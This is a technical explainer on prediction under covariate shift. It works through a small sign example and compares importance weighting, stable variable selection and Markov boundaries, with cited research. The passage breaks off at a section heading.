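# Selecting stable variables for prediction under covariate shift

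## Why an accurate model can fail when its inputs shift

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of a predictive model's inputs differs between the data analysts fit it on and the data they later apply it to, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. It is one reason a model can perform well in development and badly in use. Researchers in stable learning, a field that began in the late 2010s, address this problem by looking for the few input variables with a lasting relation to the outcome. Analysts can then fit a new model on those variables alone.

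A predictive model uses inputs X, also called covariates, features or regressors, to predict an outcome Y. In a hospital, X might include a patient's age, blood pressure and the make of the scanner, and Y might be the length of stay. Analysts fit, or train, the model on cases for which they know both X and Y. These cases follow the training distribution, and the cases the model is later used on follow the test distribution. Textbook methods assume that the two distributions are the same, but they often differ because the training data come from one environment (a hospital, region or period with its own distribution) and the model is used in another.

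The usual score for numerical predictions is mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. By this measure, the best possible prediction is E[Y|X], the mean outcome among cases with the same inputs. Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and it picks the weights, or coefficients, that minimize mean squared error on the training data. If E[Y|X] is not such a sum, the regression can only approximate it, and statisticians call the model misspecified.

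### What shifts and what stays

The joint distribution of inputs and outcome splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X). P(X) is the frequency of each combination of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome given those inputs. Under covariate shift, only P(X) changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, use this definition and also require that every combination of inputs that can occur in one environment can occur in the other. Without that condition, the training data might contain no outcomes for a test case's inputs. They call the harder task, where the test distribution is unknown during training, covariate-shift generalization. When the test inputs are known, another option is importance weighting, which weights each training case by how often its inputs occur in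 the test data relative to the training data.

Under label shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In winter, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) itself, as when a bank tightens its definition of default and a borrower with the same income and debts now counts as a defaulter. A model fitted to the old data then fails for the obvious reason that the rule it learned no longer holds.

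Failure under covariate shift is harder to explain, because the model only has to learn how Y depends on X, and that dependence stays the same when some inputs become more common and others rarer.

### A small example

Let S1 and S2 be two independent fair signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, and let Y = S1 + S2 + S1·S2. Y is 3 when both signs are positive and −1 otherwise. A third input, V, is also a sign but does not appear in the formula for Y. In the training environment, V equals the product S1·S2 with probability 0.9 and has the opposite sign otherwise. In the test environment that probability is 0.1, which reverses the correlation between V and the product. Because S1 and S2 determine Y exactly in both environments, P(Y|X) is the same in both, and the change is purely a covariate shift.

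An analyst who does not know the formula regresses Y on S1, S2 and V. All three inputs have mean zero and variance one, and no two of them correlate. (V and S1, for instance, agree exactly half the time, since S2 is a fair sign independent of S1.) In such a case the constant is the mean of Y, here zero, and each coefficient is the average product of the input with Y:

- For S1: E[S1·Y] = E[S1²] + E[S1·S2] + E[S1²·S2] = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The sum for S2 is the same.
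- For V: the terms S1 and S2 contribute nothing, and E[V·S1·S2] = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The fitted model predicts S1 + S2 + 0.8V, so its error is S1·S2 − 0.8V. This error has size 0.2 when V equals S1·S2 and 1.8 when it doesn't, which gives squared errors of 0.04 and 3.24. The mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36 in training, but rises to 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 after the reversal. The model is then hardly better than ignoring the inputs and always predicting the mean of Y, which would give an error of 3, the variance of Y.

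Without V, the regression predicts S1 + S2 and misses by S1·S2, whose square is always 1, so its error is 1 both in training and after the reversal. The model with V has a training error of 0.36. An analyst who compares the two models on fresh data from the training environment will therefore see the model with V do much better, and can be misled into choosing it.

A routine check of the inputs would not reveal the shift either. In both environments, each input is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and every pair of inputs is uncorrelated. The environments differ only in the three-way pattern among S1, S2 and V.

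Now suppose the analyst adds the product S1·S2 to the regression as a fourth input. Let b be the coefficient of V and c the coefficient of the product. The least-squares conditions are b + 0.8c = 0.8 and 0.8b + c = 1, so b = 0 and c = 1. V gets no weight even though the analyst didn't remove it and it is as strongly correlated with the product as before. The model is exact in both environments.

| Inputs in the regression | Coefficients | Training error | Error after the reversal |
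|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, V | 1, 1, 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.92 |
| S1, S2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S1, S2, V, S1·S2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Misspecification as the cause

The shift causes errors because a linear model cannot represent the product term. P(Y|X) stays fixed when X includes all the inputs, but the relation between Y and V alone can change: E[Y|V] is 0.8V in training and −0.8V afterwards. Least squares gives V a coefficient as a substitute for the missing product, and how well this works depends on the correlation between V and the product.

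*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula. The outcome is modeled as a linear part in the stable variables S (here S1 and S2), plus an omitted nonlinear part g(S), plus noise. The coefficient that least squares assigns to an unstable variable V is then the sum of three terms. The first is V's true effect, which is zero. The second is the average product of V and g(S), divided by the average of V². The third comes from any error in the coefficients of S, which affects V's coefficient when V and S are correlated. In the example, the second term is 0.8 and the third is zero.

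*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) made the same point earlier in statistics. It proves that when populations share the same mean function E[Y|X] but differ in the distribution of X, the coefficients of the best linear fit depend on that distribution if and only if the mean function is nonlinear. An analyst who had trained on the reversed environment would have found coefficients of 1, 1 and −0.8. Two teams using the same variables and method would then have published opposite findings about V, each describing its own data correctly. The paper adds that with several inputs, such differences can become almost impossible to diagnose by summarizing one variable at a time, as happens here.

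*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that plain training on the unweighted data still converges to the right answer under reasonably well-behaved covariate shift if the model class contains the truth. It also shows that when the class does not contain the truth, least squares can amplify the misspecification error by the density ratio, the factor by which some inputs are more frequent in the test data than in training. In the example, cases in which V disagrees with the product go from one in ten to nine in ten, a ratio of 9. The error grows by a factor of about 8.1, close to that upper limit.

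Misspecification is dangerous, though, only if the test data concentrate where the model is badly wrong. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, illustrate this with three cases of a straight line fitted to a nonlinear function. When the true function is a strongly bent cubic, the best line for the whole range fits poorly over a narrow part of it, and a shift towards that part does harm. When the function stays within a small distance of the line, the line's error cannot exceed that distance under any shift within the range. When the line is wrong at a single point, the error matters only if the test data concentrate there.

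Wen and colleagues also describe a test for misspecification that the econometrician Halbert White proposed in 1981, which needs no test data. The analyst fits the regression twice, once as usual and once with unequal weights on the cases. If the model is correct, both fits converge to the same coefficients as the sample grows, so different limits indicate misspecification. In the example, doubling the weight of the cases in which V and the product disagree lowers V's coefficient from 0.8 to about 0.64, while the coefficients of the regression that includes S1·S2 do not change. The test's result depends on which weights the analyst tries. Other diagnostics also have limits. Buja and colleagues point out that in models with many inputs, the residuals tend to look as the model assumes even when the model is wrong.

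One could fit a richer model instead of selecting variables, and there is a serious theoretical case for doing so. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that when the model class contains the true relation, no algorithm can beat ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data by more than a constant factor. (For regression with normally distributed noise, maximum likelihood is least squares.) They argue that this is becoming the norm, because modern models have so many parameters that they can express almost any relation.

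Two things make it hard to build a model that stays accurate when its inputs shift. The first is the number of terms it may need. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025) notes that a saturated regression, which has a separate coefficient for every combination of discrete controls, has no misspecification error. But 20 two-valued inputs have 2^20 combinations, more than a million. The second is that the data rarely allow it. A model would be immune to every shift if one setting of its parameters were the best available at every input, but Wen and colleagues judge that real data almost never meet this condition.

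The other obstacle is sample size. Ge and colleagues bound the excess error by a multiplier divided by n, the number of training cases, and the multiplier depends on the shift. For linear regression, it is the trace of the product of two matrices, the test inputs' matrix of average products and the inverse of the same matrix for the training inputs. If Y in the example carried some noise, the four-input model would have a multiplier of 4 without a shift and about 11.1 after the reversal. After the reversal, it would need nearly three times as many training cases for the same accuracy, even though it contains the right formula.

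With very few training rows, the data may not distinguish V from S1·S2 at all. In ten rows, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that the two are equal in every row, and any split of the weight between them then fits perfectly. An even split has zero error on those rows but an error of 0.9 in the reversed environment. A model of the correct class can still fail this way when the sample contains no cases in which the stable variable and its imitation differ. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) consider this situation in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, with many features and perhaps limited data. They point out that the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, then omits variables that matter, and the coefficients on the variables it keeps come to depend on correlations that may not last.

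### How biased samples create the correlation

V need not have any real connection with S1 and S2. Suppose that in the population V is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of S1 and S2, so it agrees with the product half the time. If the collected data include 90% of the cases that agree but only 10% of those that disagree, V agrees with the product in 90% of the collected cases, as in the example's training environment.

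Sample selection leaves P(Y|X) unchanged as long as a case's chance of entering the sample depends only on its inputs. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X, selected) equals P(Y|X) multiplied by P(selected|X, Y)/P(selected|X), and this ratio is 1 if selection doesn't depend on Y given X. If it does, for example because a clinic keeps records mainly of patients who did badly, then P(Y|X) in the sample is distorted, and the problem is no longer pure covariate shift.

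Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, illustrate the harm with photographs of dogs. In a training set where most dogs stand on grass, grass predicts the label "dog", and a classifier that gives weight to it fails on a dog in snow, even though the dogs themselves are no different.

During the pandemic, several groups trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* tested such models on held-out images from the collection they were trained on and on images from other hospital systems. Their predictive performance fell by half on the images from other systems. The researchers had expected a collection from a single region to contain fewer misleading correlations, but models trained on one also performed well on its held-out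 images and poorly on external ones. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, also found high accuracy on sources that the training data covered and poor accuracy on others. They suggest that networks can pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned. If most of the infected patients in a collection were scanned on one machine, traces of that machine in the image would predict infection in that collection but not in others.

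These networks were flexible, nonlinear models, so flexibility alone did not prevent their failure. However, the studies do not establish that P(Y|X) stayed the same across hospitals, and some images from a new machine may resemble nothing in the training set. The studies are good evidence that models exploit traces of where an image came from, but weaker evidence about covariate shift in the strict sense.

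### Where stable learning came from

By the late 2010s there were established methods for handling shift, but each needed information that is often missing. Some required inputs from the test distribution. Others looked for relations that held across several training environments, which helps only if the environments are labelled and differ in the ways that will matter later. Shen and colleagues, in a paper that appeared at the ACM Multimedia conference in October 2018, addressed the case with no test inputs, a single training set without environment labels, and an unknown selection bias.

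Shen and colleagues borrowed a method from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments without a randomised experiment. Analysts in that field often reweight cases so that treated and untreated groups look alike in every other respect. Shen and colleagues treated each feature in turn as the treatment and sought a single set of weights that would balance the remaining features in every case, while fitting a weighted logistic regression. They hoped the weights would remove the coefficients of features like the grass and preserve those of features with a lasting effect.

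In the 2018 paper, Kuang and colleagues made the aim measurable. A model should have a low average error across environments and a low "stability error", the standard deviation of its error across those environments. In the example's two environments, the regression with V has an average error of 1.64 and a stability error of 1.81, while the regression without V has an average error of 1 and a stability error of 0. Their method also balanced the features by weighting, after compressing them with a neural network. It relies on strong assumptions, above all that no unobserved variable influences both the features and the outcome. They call the stable features "causal" but acknowledge that "structural" may be a better word in some applications, since ears and whiskers do not cause a photograph to show a cat.

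Both of these first methods worked only with binary features and outcomes, and neither dealt with misspecification. Kuang and colleagues set out to fill that gap in 2020. Two years later, Peng Cui and Susan Athey described the wider programme in a Perspective in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They argued that causal ideas, which are usually used in machine learning for decisions and interventions, can also improve prediction where its stability, explainability and fairness matter.

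Shen and colleagues considered selecting the causal variables first and then training a model on them. They decided against it, arguing that the result is sensitive to the selection threshold and that a procedure in separate steps is hard to optimise, so they learned weights and coefficients together. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) later returned to selecting variables first in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, where they use the weights only to select variables and then retrain on those variables alone.

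## Choosing between reweighting the loss and selecting variables

Variable selection removes an input like V. Importance weighting, an older remedy, keeps all the inputs and changes how much each training case counts. Hidetoshi Shimodaira described it in a 2000 paper. Weighting can do better than selection when the analyst knows how the inputs will be distributed where the model is used, but much worse when the analyst is wrong.

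### How importance weighting works

The analyst needs training cases with outcomes and a sample of inputs from the test environment. The outcomes of the test cases can be missing. The procedure is short:

1. For each training case, estimate the density ratio w(x) = P_test(x)/P_train(x).
2. Multiply the case's loss (in regression, its squared error) by w(x).
3. Choose the coefficients that minimize the sum of the weighted losses.

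For any fixed model, the weighted training loss equals the test loss in expectation. Two lines show why, written here for inputs with finitely many values:

E_train[w(X)·loss] = Σ P_train(x) · [P_test(x)/P_train(x)] · E[loss | x]

= Σ P_test(x) · E[loss | x] = E_test[loss]

The argument uses the same E[loss | x] for both environments, which is correct because covariate shift does not change P(Y|X). It also divides by P_train(x), so the training inputs must cover all the test inputs. If V had matched S1·S2 in every training case, no weighting could have compensated for the lack of cases where they differ.

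This overlap can hold formally and still be too weak for reweighting to be usable. If a single normally distributed input has standard deviation 1.5 in training and 1 in the test environment, the ratio of test to training density never exceeds 1.5. If the two environments are swapped, the ratio grows without limit in the tails, and the average squared weight is infinite. Ge and colleagues require a bounded ratio for their error bound on weighted maximum likelihood, but not for their bound on the unweighted version.

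Analysts rarely know the ratio, but they can estimate it without estimating the two densities. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, train a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. If the classifier is fitted to equal numbers of both, and p is its estimated probability that a case comes from the test data, the estimated ratio for that case is p/(1 − p). In the running example, nine in ten of the pooled cases where V disagrees with S1·S2 come from the reversed environment, so p is 0.9 and the ratio is 9.

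The classifier can be misspecified too. The two environments differ only in the three-way pattern among S1, S2 and V, so a logistic regression on these inputs cannot distinguish them, even with pairwise products added. It returns p = 0.5 for every case, so every weight is 1 and the weighted regression is identical to the ordinary one, with the same error of 2.92. The classifier needs the triple product S1·S2·V as an input, or enough flexibility to learn it, and an analyst with a model that flexible could have used one to predict Y directly.

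### The example with a known target

Suppose the analyst has the right weights and knows that the reversed environment is the target. Each case where V agrees with S1·S2 gets a weight of 1/9, and each case where they disagree gets a weight of 9.

The weighted data then follow the reversed environment, so V's coefficient becomes −0.8 and the error there is 0.36, compared with 1 for the regression without V. With the correct sign, V is as useful a substitute for the missing product as it was in training. Selection loses that information by dropping V.

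The gain from weighting depends entirely on the target distribution. If the inputs still follow the training distribution, the weighted model's error is 2.92. If the analyst gives the reversed environment probability q and otherwise expects no change, the weighted model's expected error is 0.36q + 2.92(1 − q), which is below 1 only if q exceeds 0.75. A more careful analyst would weight towards a mixture of the two environments. If both are equally likely, V and the product are uncorrelated in the mixture, so the best coefficient for V is zero and weighting gives the same model as dropping V.

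These figures assume unlimited data. In a real sample, the disagreeing cases are a tenth of the rows but carry nine tenths of the total weight, so with 100 rows, about ten largely decide the fit. The usual measure of this reduction in usable data is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted cases the weighted data are equivalent to. The average weight here is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.9 × 1/81 + 0.1 × 81, or about 8.11. The effective sample size is therefore 1/8.11, or about 12%, of the actual sample size, so 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to roughly 123 equally weighted ones.

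### Shifts that do not matter for the outcome

The density ratio covers every input, including those unrelated to Y. Jiao and colleagues point out that a shift in an irrelevant, independent input changes the weights and can raise the variance of the weighted loss even when the analyst knows the ratio exactly. Suppose the example also includes an input U, independent of all the other variables, that equals +1 in 90% of training cases and 10% of test cases, and −1 otherwise. The weights for U multiply the existing ones, and the effective sample size falls from 12% of the sample to 1.5%, or about 15 of the 1,000 cases.

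Their remedy is to learn a lower-dimensional representation of the inputs that keeps the information about the outcome, estimate the density ratio between the two environments in that representation, and then fit a weighted predictor on it. They prove error bounds for the case where the representation loses no information about the outcome. If the functions involved have smoothness β, the bound shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)) with d compressed dimensions, compared with n^(−β/(2β+p)) with all p inputs. With β = 2, 20 inputs and 2 compressed dimensions, the rate is n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/12). On six synthetic and real datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants they compared under the same conditions.

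Selection and weighting are therefore compatible, and selecting first can make the weights less extreme. Jiao and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Maia Polo and Vicente that feature selection can raise the effective sample size. In the running example, S1 and S2 hold all the information about Y and have the same joint distribution in both environments, so selecting only these two makes every weight 1 and the effective sample size equal to the full sample size. But a linear model on S1 and S2 still has an error of 1, worse than the 0.36 from weighting with all three inputs. Selection gives its full benefit only if the final model can also represent the product.

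### Weighting part of the way

An analyst can also correct partially for the shift by raising the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 makes every weight 1, which gives ordinary least squares, and setting λ = 1 gives the full correction. In the running example, V's coefficient is (9 − 81^λ)/(9 + 81^λ), and the coefficients of S1 and S2 stay at 1.

| λ | Coefficient of V | Error if the environment reverses | Error if nothing changes | Effective share of the sample |
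|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 2.92 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 2.05 | 0.18 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.36 | 2.92 | 0.12 |

At the halfway point, the weighted regression gives V a coefficient of zero and matches the regression without V, but weighting reduces the effective sample size by almost two thirds. Dropping V gives the same result without that loss.

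The best λ depends on the strength of the shift, the noise and the degree of misspecification, which the analyst doesn't know. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit a weighted regression for each λ on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, ..., 1, and average the coefficients instead of picking one λ. They choose each fit's share of the average by minimizing a criterion with two terms. The first is the squared distance, on the target inputs, between the averaged predictions and those of the fully weighted fit, which is nearly unbiased for the target but noisy. The second is a penalty on the noise common to the average and the fully weighted fit. A larger penalty moves the average towards ordinary least squares.

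They prove that when the linear model is misspecified, the error of this average approaches that of the best possible average of the same fits. When the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample, the shares concentrate on the fits with little or no weighting. The proofs require a bounded density ratio and good estimates of it.

The simulations used a linear model that omitted two cubic terms and an interaction, with 50 to 200 training cases. Ordinary least squares did well when the sample was small and the outcome noisy, because its lower variance outweighed its bias. With less noise, stronger weighting became more competitive. The averaging method stayed competitive throughout.

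Zhang and colleagues also predicted birth weights in the United States, training on records from 2016 and testing on records from 2024. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they measured how much each of ten methods' squared error exceeded that of the best method. With 50 training cases, the average gap was 0.0103 squared kilograms for model averaging, 0.0112 for ordinary least squares and 0.0142 for full importance weighting. With 200 cases, the gaps were 0.0005, 0.0009 and 0.0010. Full weighting came last at every sample size, and capping the weights at their 90th percentile barely improved it. The differences are small in absolute terms, and the relation between these inputs and birth weight may have changed over the eight years. Even so, the result is a reason not to apply full weights to a small sample by default.

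### When weighting brings nothing

If the model class contains the true relation, the weights have no bias to correct and only add variance. Ge and colleagues show that the error bound for weighted maximum likelihood is then at least as large as the bound for ordinary maximum likelihood. In the running example, for the regression that includes S1·S2, with some noise in Y, weighting raises the multiplier after the reversal from about 11.1 to about 25.3. The analyst would need more than twice as many cases to reach the same accuracy.

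The ranking can change when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified problems ordinary maximum likelihood fails to converge to the best parameters for the target, even with unlimited data, while the weighted version does converge to them. They also prove that no method can beat weighting by more than a constant factor in certain worst cases constructed for the proof. Theory supports weighting most clearly when the model is simple and misspecified and the weights are moderate.

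Reweighting has a different problem with large neural networks, which can often fit every training case. A straight line fitted to curved data must have errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. A network that classifies all its training cases correctly has no such errors for the weights to shift.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to separate photographs of cats and dogs, with relative weights on the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed the share of test images that the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data this effect had disappeared. For each of the 17 weightings, they combined nine training runs into one model by majority vote. On an average test image, 82% of these 17 models agreed on the label. Runs that differed only in their random starting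 point agreed 78% of the time.

A language model trained to recognize paraphrases behaved the same way, although it took over 100 passes through the data to settle and practitioners usually stop after three or four. The effect of the weights partly returned with L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The analyst therefore has to control the shift correction through a setting meant for something else. Leaving out cases from one class, instead of giving them less weight, did change the predictions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that the effect of weighting fades during training.

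Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical account of the finding in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In the linear case, when a line can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual classification loss moves towards the line with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest cases. Giving a case a weight of 3 is the same as entering it three times, and since duplicates don't move the nearest cases, the widest-margin line stays the same.

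Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the failure to the loss function. The usual loss falls off exponentially as a case moves to the safe side of the boundary, so the nearest cases dominate. They replace it with a loss that falls off more slowly, as a power of the distance, and prove that the final classifier then depends on the weights. In a model problem with one rare class, they show that the error of the widest-margin classifier stays above 1/8, while the error of their classifier can approach zero. They get this result by raising the usual weights to the third power. In experiments on two image datasets, the new loss improved test accuracy by as much as 9% over the weighted standard loss.

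Byrd and Lipton weighted cases by class, which corresponds to label shift. The argument about margins applies to any fixed positive weights, so the effect of weights based on inputs should fade too, but they didn't test this. A network can still fail under covariate shift even when the effect of the weights fades, as the chest X-ray models did. An analyst who wants to weight a large network needs a suitable loss, regularization or early stopping, and should check that the weights change its predictions.

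### Keeping every feature that some shift might require

Importance weighting needs a single target distribution, but an analyst might know only that the shift will stay within certain limits. Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift*, consider a manufacturer that must decide which sensors to build into a device. Each user will later refit a lasso with weights for their own environment. The manufacturer wants to leave out only sensors that no user's model would select.

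Hanada and colleagues let each training case's weight vary between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, with δ below 1 and the average weight fixed at 1. In the lasso, each feature has a score that depends on the weighted data and the optimal solution, and if the score is below the penalty level, the feature's coefficient is zero. Since trying every allowed set of weights is impossible, they fit the model once with equal weights, bound how far the optimal solution can move under any allowed weights, and use that bound to compute an upper limit on each feature's score. They remove a feature if this limit is below the penalty level. For a finite sample, every removed feature is guaranteed to have a zero coefficient under all allowed weights, though the method may keep some other features for which this is also true.

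On sixteen datasets, the method removed more features when the penalty was strong and the allowed shift small. Even the largest allowed shift changed the weights by a total of about 1 across all cases, so in a dataset of 1,000 cases each weight could move by only 0.1%. Hanada and colleagues did not measure prediction accuracy, because removing a feature with a zero coefficient cannot affect it. The method cannot cover the reversal in the running example, which has a weight of 9, for any δ.

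The method also serves a different purpose from stable learning. In the running example, a lasso with equal weights and a modest penalty already selects V, so V belongs to the safe set. Keeping V makes sense if the user will refit the model and can give V a new coefficient, but V is the variable to remove if the model will be used without refitting.

### Which method suits which situation

If the sample is large and checks on the training data show no sign of misspecification, ordinary fitting on all the inputs is the best starting point. If the model is misspecified, the choice between reweighting the loss and selecting variables depends mainly on what the analyst knows about the environments.

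| What the analyst has | Method to prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the target environment | Importance weighting, softened or averaged over λ if the effective sample size is small | The fit can use V with the sign it has in the target: an error of 0.36 in the example, compared with 1 without V |
| Training data with environment labels, but no target inputs | Selection by comparing the environments | A coefficient that is 0.8 in one environment and −0.8 in another exposes V, and no density ratio is needed |
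| Neither | Selection with independence weights, which make the inputs statistically independent of one another, followed by retraining | These weights need only the training inputs, and without V the error is 1 whichever way its correlation turns |

Target inputs are not enough if the target distribution keeps changing. A hospital that weights its model towards this year's patients must reweight and refit it when next year's patients differ, and the model may predict poorly until then. If the analyst cannot refit that often, the situation is closer to the last row of the table.

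## Defining the variables to keep

To select variables, an analyst needs a rule that uses only the training distribution to separate inputs like S1 and S2 from inputs like V. Correlation with the outcome does not work, because in the running example V has a training correlation of 0.46 with Y, not far below the 0.58 for S1 and S2.

Xu and colleagues base their rule on the conditional mean. A set S of inputs is a stable variable set if, in the training distribution,

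E[Y|S] = E[Y|X]

A set of inputs S is a stable variable set if the best prediction from S is always the same as the best prediction from all the inputs. It is a minimal stable variable set if removing any member makes this false. The members of the minimal set are the stable variables, and all other inputs are unstable.

In the running example, E[Y|X] is S1 + S2 + S1·S2. The three inputs have eight subsets, including the empty one. For each subset, the table gives the best prediction a fully flexible model could learn from unlimited training data, and that prediction's mean squared error in both environments.

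| Inputs in the set | Best prediction in training | Training error | Error after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| S1 (or S2) | S1 (or S2) | 2 | 2 |
| V | 0.8V | 2.36 | 4.92 |
| S1 and V | S1 + 0.8V + 0.8·S1·V | 0.72 | 5.84 |
| S2 and V | S2 + 0.8V + 0.8·S2·V | 0.72 | 5.84 |
| S1 and S2 | S1 + S2 + S1·S2 | 0 | 0 |
| S1, S2 and V | S1 + S2 + S1·S2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two sets reproduce E[Y|X], so only they are stable. The minimal one is {S1, S2}, since neither variable is enough alone. The pair {S1, V} predicts well in training, but after the reversal its error is almost twice that of always predicting the mean.

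### Why the set is optimal under every covariate shift

The main theorem uses two terms from *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (Strobl and Visweswaran, 2015). A set of inputs is an optimal predictor if a given learning algorithm cannot score better with any other set. An optimal predictor is a minimal and optimal predictor if no smaller subset of it scores as well.

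Xu and colleagues prove that a set of variables is a minimal and optimal predictor in the test distribution if and only if it is a minimal stable variable set in the training distribution. They assume covariate shift where both distributions have the same support (the same possible combinations of inputs). They also assume that the learning algorithm can approximate any conditional mean, and that only an accurate estimate of E[Y|X] achieves the best score.

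For squared error, the reason is visible in one identity. Let h(S) be any prediction that uses only the inputs in S. Its error in the test environment is

E[(Y − h(S))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − h(S))²]

The first term is noise that no prediction from X can remove. The second is zero only if h(S) equals E[Y|X] for every combination of inputs that occurs. Such an h exists exactly when E[Y|X] depends only on the inputs in S. Covariate shift does not change the function E[Y|X], and how often each value of V occurs does not affect whether the function depends on V. A set that is stable in training is therefore stable in every environment with the same support.

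Minimality depends on the condition on the support. If the test environment contained only cases with S2 = +1, then Y would equal 1 + 2·S1, so {S1, S2} would still be optimal, but S1 alone would be enough. The theorem does not cover test environments with new combinations of inputs.

### Why there is only one minimal set

The second theorem requires a strictly positive density, which means that any values the inputs can take individually must also be possible together. The training environment of the running example meets this condition. Each of the four combinations in which V agrees with S1·S2 has probability 22.5%, and each of the other four has probability 2.5%.

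Under this condition, Xu and colleagues prove that there is exactly one minimal stable variable set. The main step is to show that if two sets are stable, the inputs they share also form a stable set. Let c be the values of the shared inputs, a the values of those only in the first set and b the values of those only in the second. Because both sets are stable,

E[Y|c, a] = E[Y|X] = E[Y|c, b]

If we change a while keeping b and c fixed, the right-hand side stays the same because it does not contain a. The prediction therefore cannot change, so E[Y|X] must depend on c alone. This step requires positivity, which guarantees that every value of a can occur together with the same b and c.

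The minimal stable set is unique. If there were two, the inputs they share would also form a stable set. A minimal set contains no smaller stable set, so both must equal the shared set, and therefore each other.

### Larger sets are also stable

By the same theorem, every set that contains the minimal set is also stable, including the set of all inputs. So although the analyst can safely discard V, doing so gains nothing with unlimited data and a flexible enough learner, as the last two rows of the table show. It helps only when the model or the data are limited.

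In the first section, the model was limited, so the linear regression used V as a substitute for the missing product. Limited data causes error even when the model is flexible. Suppose Y also has noise with variance σ², and the analyst predicts with a table of means, one for each combination of inputs. In a large sample of n cases, estimating these means adds an error of about σ²/n times the sum, over all combinations, of each combination's test probability divided by its training probability.

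Without V there are four combinations, each with probability 25% in both environments, so the sum is 4. With V there are eight, and the sum is 8 if nothing changes. After the reversal it is 4 × 1/9 + 4 × 9, or about 36.4. An analyst who keeps V then needs about nine times as many training cases as one who drops it to reach the same accuracy, because the combinations that have become common have few training cases.

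A simulation by Xu and colleagues had a similar result. They generated data with ten inputs, five of them stable, and ranked the inputs with one of the weighting methods described in the next section. They then trained a neural network on different numbers of the highest-ranked inputs and tested it in ten environments with different correlations. The network did best with exactly the five stable variables, even though there were 10,000 training cases. However, it had only two hidden layers of five units each, so the result does not show how much of the effect was due to limited data and how much to the limited model.

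### The Markov boundary

Statisticians had a similar concept, the Markov blanket, long before stable learning. A Markov blanket of Y is a set of inputs such that, given the set, Y is statistically independent of all the other inputs. A Markov boundary is a blanket with no smaller blanket inside it. A blanket must preserve the whole distribution P(Y|X), while a stable variable set only needs to preserve its mean.

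Strobl and Visweswaran give an example with two inputs in which the Markov boundary and the minimal stable variable set differ. Let Y = f(X1) + noise, where the standard deviation of the noise depends on X2. Then X2 affects the spread of Y around its mean but not the mean itself, so the Markov boundary is {X1, X2}, while the minimal stable variable set is {X1}. Xu and colleagues also use this example, and prove that the minimal stable variable set is always a subset of the Markov boundary when the density is strictly positive.

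The right set of variables to keep depends on what the analyst wants to predict. X2 cannot lower the mean squared error of a perfectly fitted model. But an analyst who also reports a range for each prediction, such as a 90% interval for a patient's length of stay, needs X2 to know how wide the range should be.

For an outcome coded 0 or 1, the two sets are the same. The mean E[Y|X] is then the probability P(Y = 1|X), which determines the whole distribution, so no input can affect the spread without affecting the mean. Xu and colleagues say the boundary can contain unnecessary variables in binary classification, but this cannot happen under their own definitions.

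Xu and colleagues also give a practical reason to prefer the stable set. Algorithms that search for the boundary mostly rely on tests of conditional independence, and a 2020 paper by Shah and Peters proved that conditional independence is particularly hard to test. Xu and colleagues prove that a weighted regression can find the stable set without such tests, under ideal conditions that the next section explains.

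### Direct causes and effects of the outcome

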